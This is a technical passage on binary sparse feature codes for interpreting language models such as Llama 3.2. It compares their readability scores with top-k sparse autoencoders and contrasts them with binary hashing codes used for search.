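Here p̄ᵢ is the share of tokens in the batch for which bit *i* is 1, H is the bit's entropy, and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between bits *i* and *j*. (The formula as printed includes only the −p log₂ p part of the entropy, which is also zero when a bit never changes.) Spectral hashing requires every bit to be balanced, and so to have the highest possible entropy. This objective instead favors low entropy, so a bit should vary only if that helps to rebuild the input. Barlow's proposal for recoding data is similar in this respect.

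If a bit in this code is 1 nearly all the time, its 0s are the informative values. Cho and colleagues therefore measure how far a bit departs from its average, p̄, using log₂|*b* − p̄|, which they call burstiness. For a bit that is 1 on 90% of tokens, a 1 gives −3.3 and a 0 gives −0.15. They count a bit as active on a token if its burstiness is among the ten highest. This is a sensible way to decide which value of a bit carries the meaning.

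The burstiness calculation also changes which features count as frequent. A bit that is 1 on half of the tokens has a burstiness of −1 whatever its value, so it will hardly ever reach the top ten. The researchers report that their code has no features that are active very often, and they partly credit the burstiness calculation. The bits that Quirke and colleagues found troublesome could still be in the code without ever counting as active. Counting how often each bit is 1 would show whether the entropy penalty removes them.

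### What its features look like

To score the features, Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five tokens on which a feature was active and had it describe what they had in common. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the description fitted up to eight further tokens. The score is the share of yes answers. The table compares the method with a top-k sparse autoencoder. "Active" is the number of features active often enough to test.

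| Language model and layer | Binary, active | Binary, score | Top-k, active | Top-k, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 5 | 3,012 | 0.439 | 3,531 | 0.445 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 9 | 4,675 | 0.394 | 3,179 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 11 | 5,464 | 0.382 | 3,417 | 0.452 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 14 | 6,120 | 0.323 | 2,702 | 0.418 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, layer 20 | 9,308 | 0.348 | 3,234 | 0.425 |

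The binary code has more active features in every layer but one, but its average score is lower in all five. Cho and colleagues also count "interpretable" features, which need only a single yes to qualify. They argue that the average is low because their method finds additional, more complex features, and that it becomes the highest once low-scoring features are dropped. In layer 11, the best 3,500 binary features average 0.574, but this comparison keeps the other methods' weak features. Dropping only the top-k features that score zero would leave 2,684 features with an average of 0.575. The binary code's advantage is therefore the number of readable features rather than how readable they are.

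The test also includes no tokens on which the feature is inactive, so a description can be too broad without scoring lower. A description that fits half of all nouns could get a perfect score even if the feature is active on only a few of those nouns.

Some features still look convincing. One was active on "head", "arms", "heart", "eyes", "hand", "chin" and "lips", and the description "body part nouns" fitted every test token. Another feature has a simple meaning but scored zero because its description was wrong. It was active on the first part of "trembled" in several sentences, and GPT-4.1 described it as being about trembling or shaking. But it was also active on the start of "lemme", and these tokens all end in "em".

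Cho and colleagues also tried reading groups of bits as binary numbers before decoding. Groups of four reduced the reconstruction error by 40%, from 0.0110 to 0.0066, and almost halved the number of active features, from 5,464 to 2,841. They take this to mean that the plain binary code splits continuous properties into several features. They interpret the combined numbers instead of the individual bits.

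### How these codes differ from search codes

| | Typical search code | Binary features in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 to 256 bits | Thousands to over 100,000 |
| Share of items for which a bit is 1 | About half | Well under 1% on average with top-k |
| What the code describes | A whole image or document | One token in its context |
| Training goal | Similar items get nearby codes | Rebuild or predict the model's numbers |

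These codes can use rare features because they are very wide. It takes about 5,600 independent bits that are each 1 on 0.1% of tokens to carry as much information as 64 balanced bits. A search code that long would lose much of its memory advantage unless it stored only the positions of the ones. High scores for rare features therefore don't show that a 64-bit search code could also have readable bits.

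If anything, the frequent features are more like the bits in a balanced search code. Each of those bits is 1 for half of the items, about as often as the least readable binary feature in Quirke and colleagues' study. The comparison isn't exact, because the frequent features may represent whatever the rare ones leave out, whereas all the bits in a balanced code contribute equally. But it suggests that the rounding itself does little for readability when every bit has to be on so often.

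The decoder affects what the bits mean. In a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, every active feature adds a fixed vector, so replacing a feature with an XOR makes the reconstruction less accurate. Suppose a token's activation vector is the sum of a vector for "French" and a vector for "city", each present half the time and independently. A code with one bit for "French" and one for the XOR of "French" and "city" can't rebuild the "city" part by addition, because "city" is uncorrelated with either bit. Hamming distances penalize such replacements only slightly in a long code. ISBC has an additive decoder and 16 bits, so short codes can also be constrained by addition.

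Addition still doesn't guarantee the intended features when the code has more bits than it needs. The same tokens could have three features, for "French but not a city", "a city but not French" and "a French city". The third feature's vector would be the sum of the other two. Reconstruction would be equally good, and each token would need at most one active feature instead of two, so a limit on active features favors this version. Someone who didn't notice that the first feature stays off for "Paris" could mistake it for "French". *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for continuous features: when a code is wider than the number of true features, several solutions can reach zero error under the paper's approximation, and some recover none of the true features. Its theorems assume that an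 active feature keeps its strength, so they don't cover binary codes directly.

The testing methods carry over to search bits better than the results do. Tests of names for search bits should also include similar-looking items among the negative examples. The plain and weighted averages would be the same for balanced bits but could differ for ISBC or the fruit fly codes. Some methods avoid combinations by assigning each token a single code. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) matches each token's vector to the nearest one in a learned set and interprets the tokens that share a match as one concept. This is closer to clustering than to a code of separate bits, and it can't describe a token as both French and a city unless one of its concepts combines the two.
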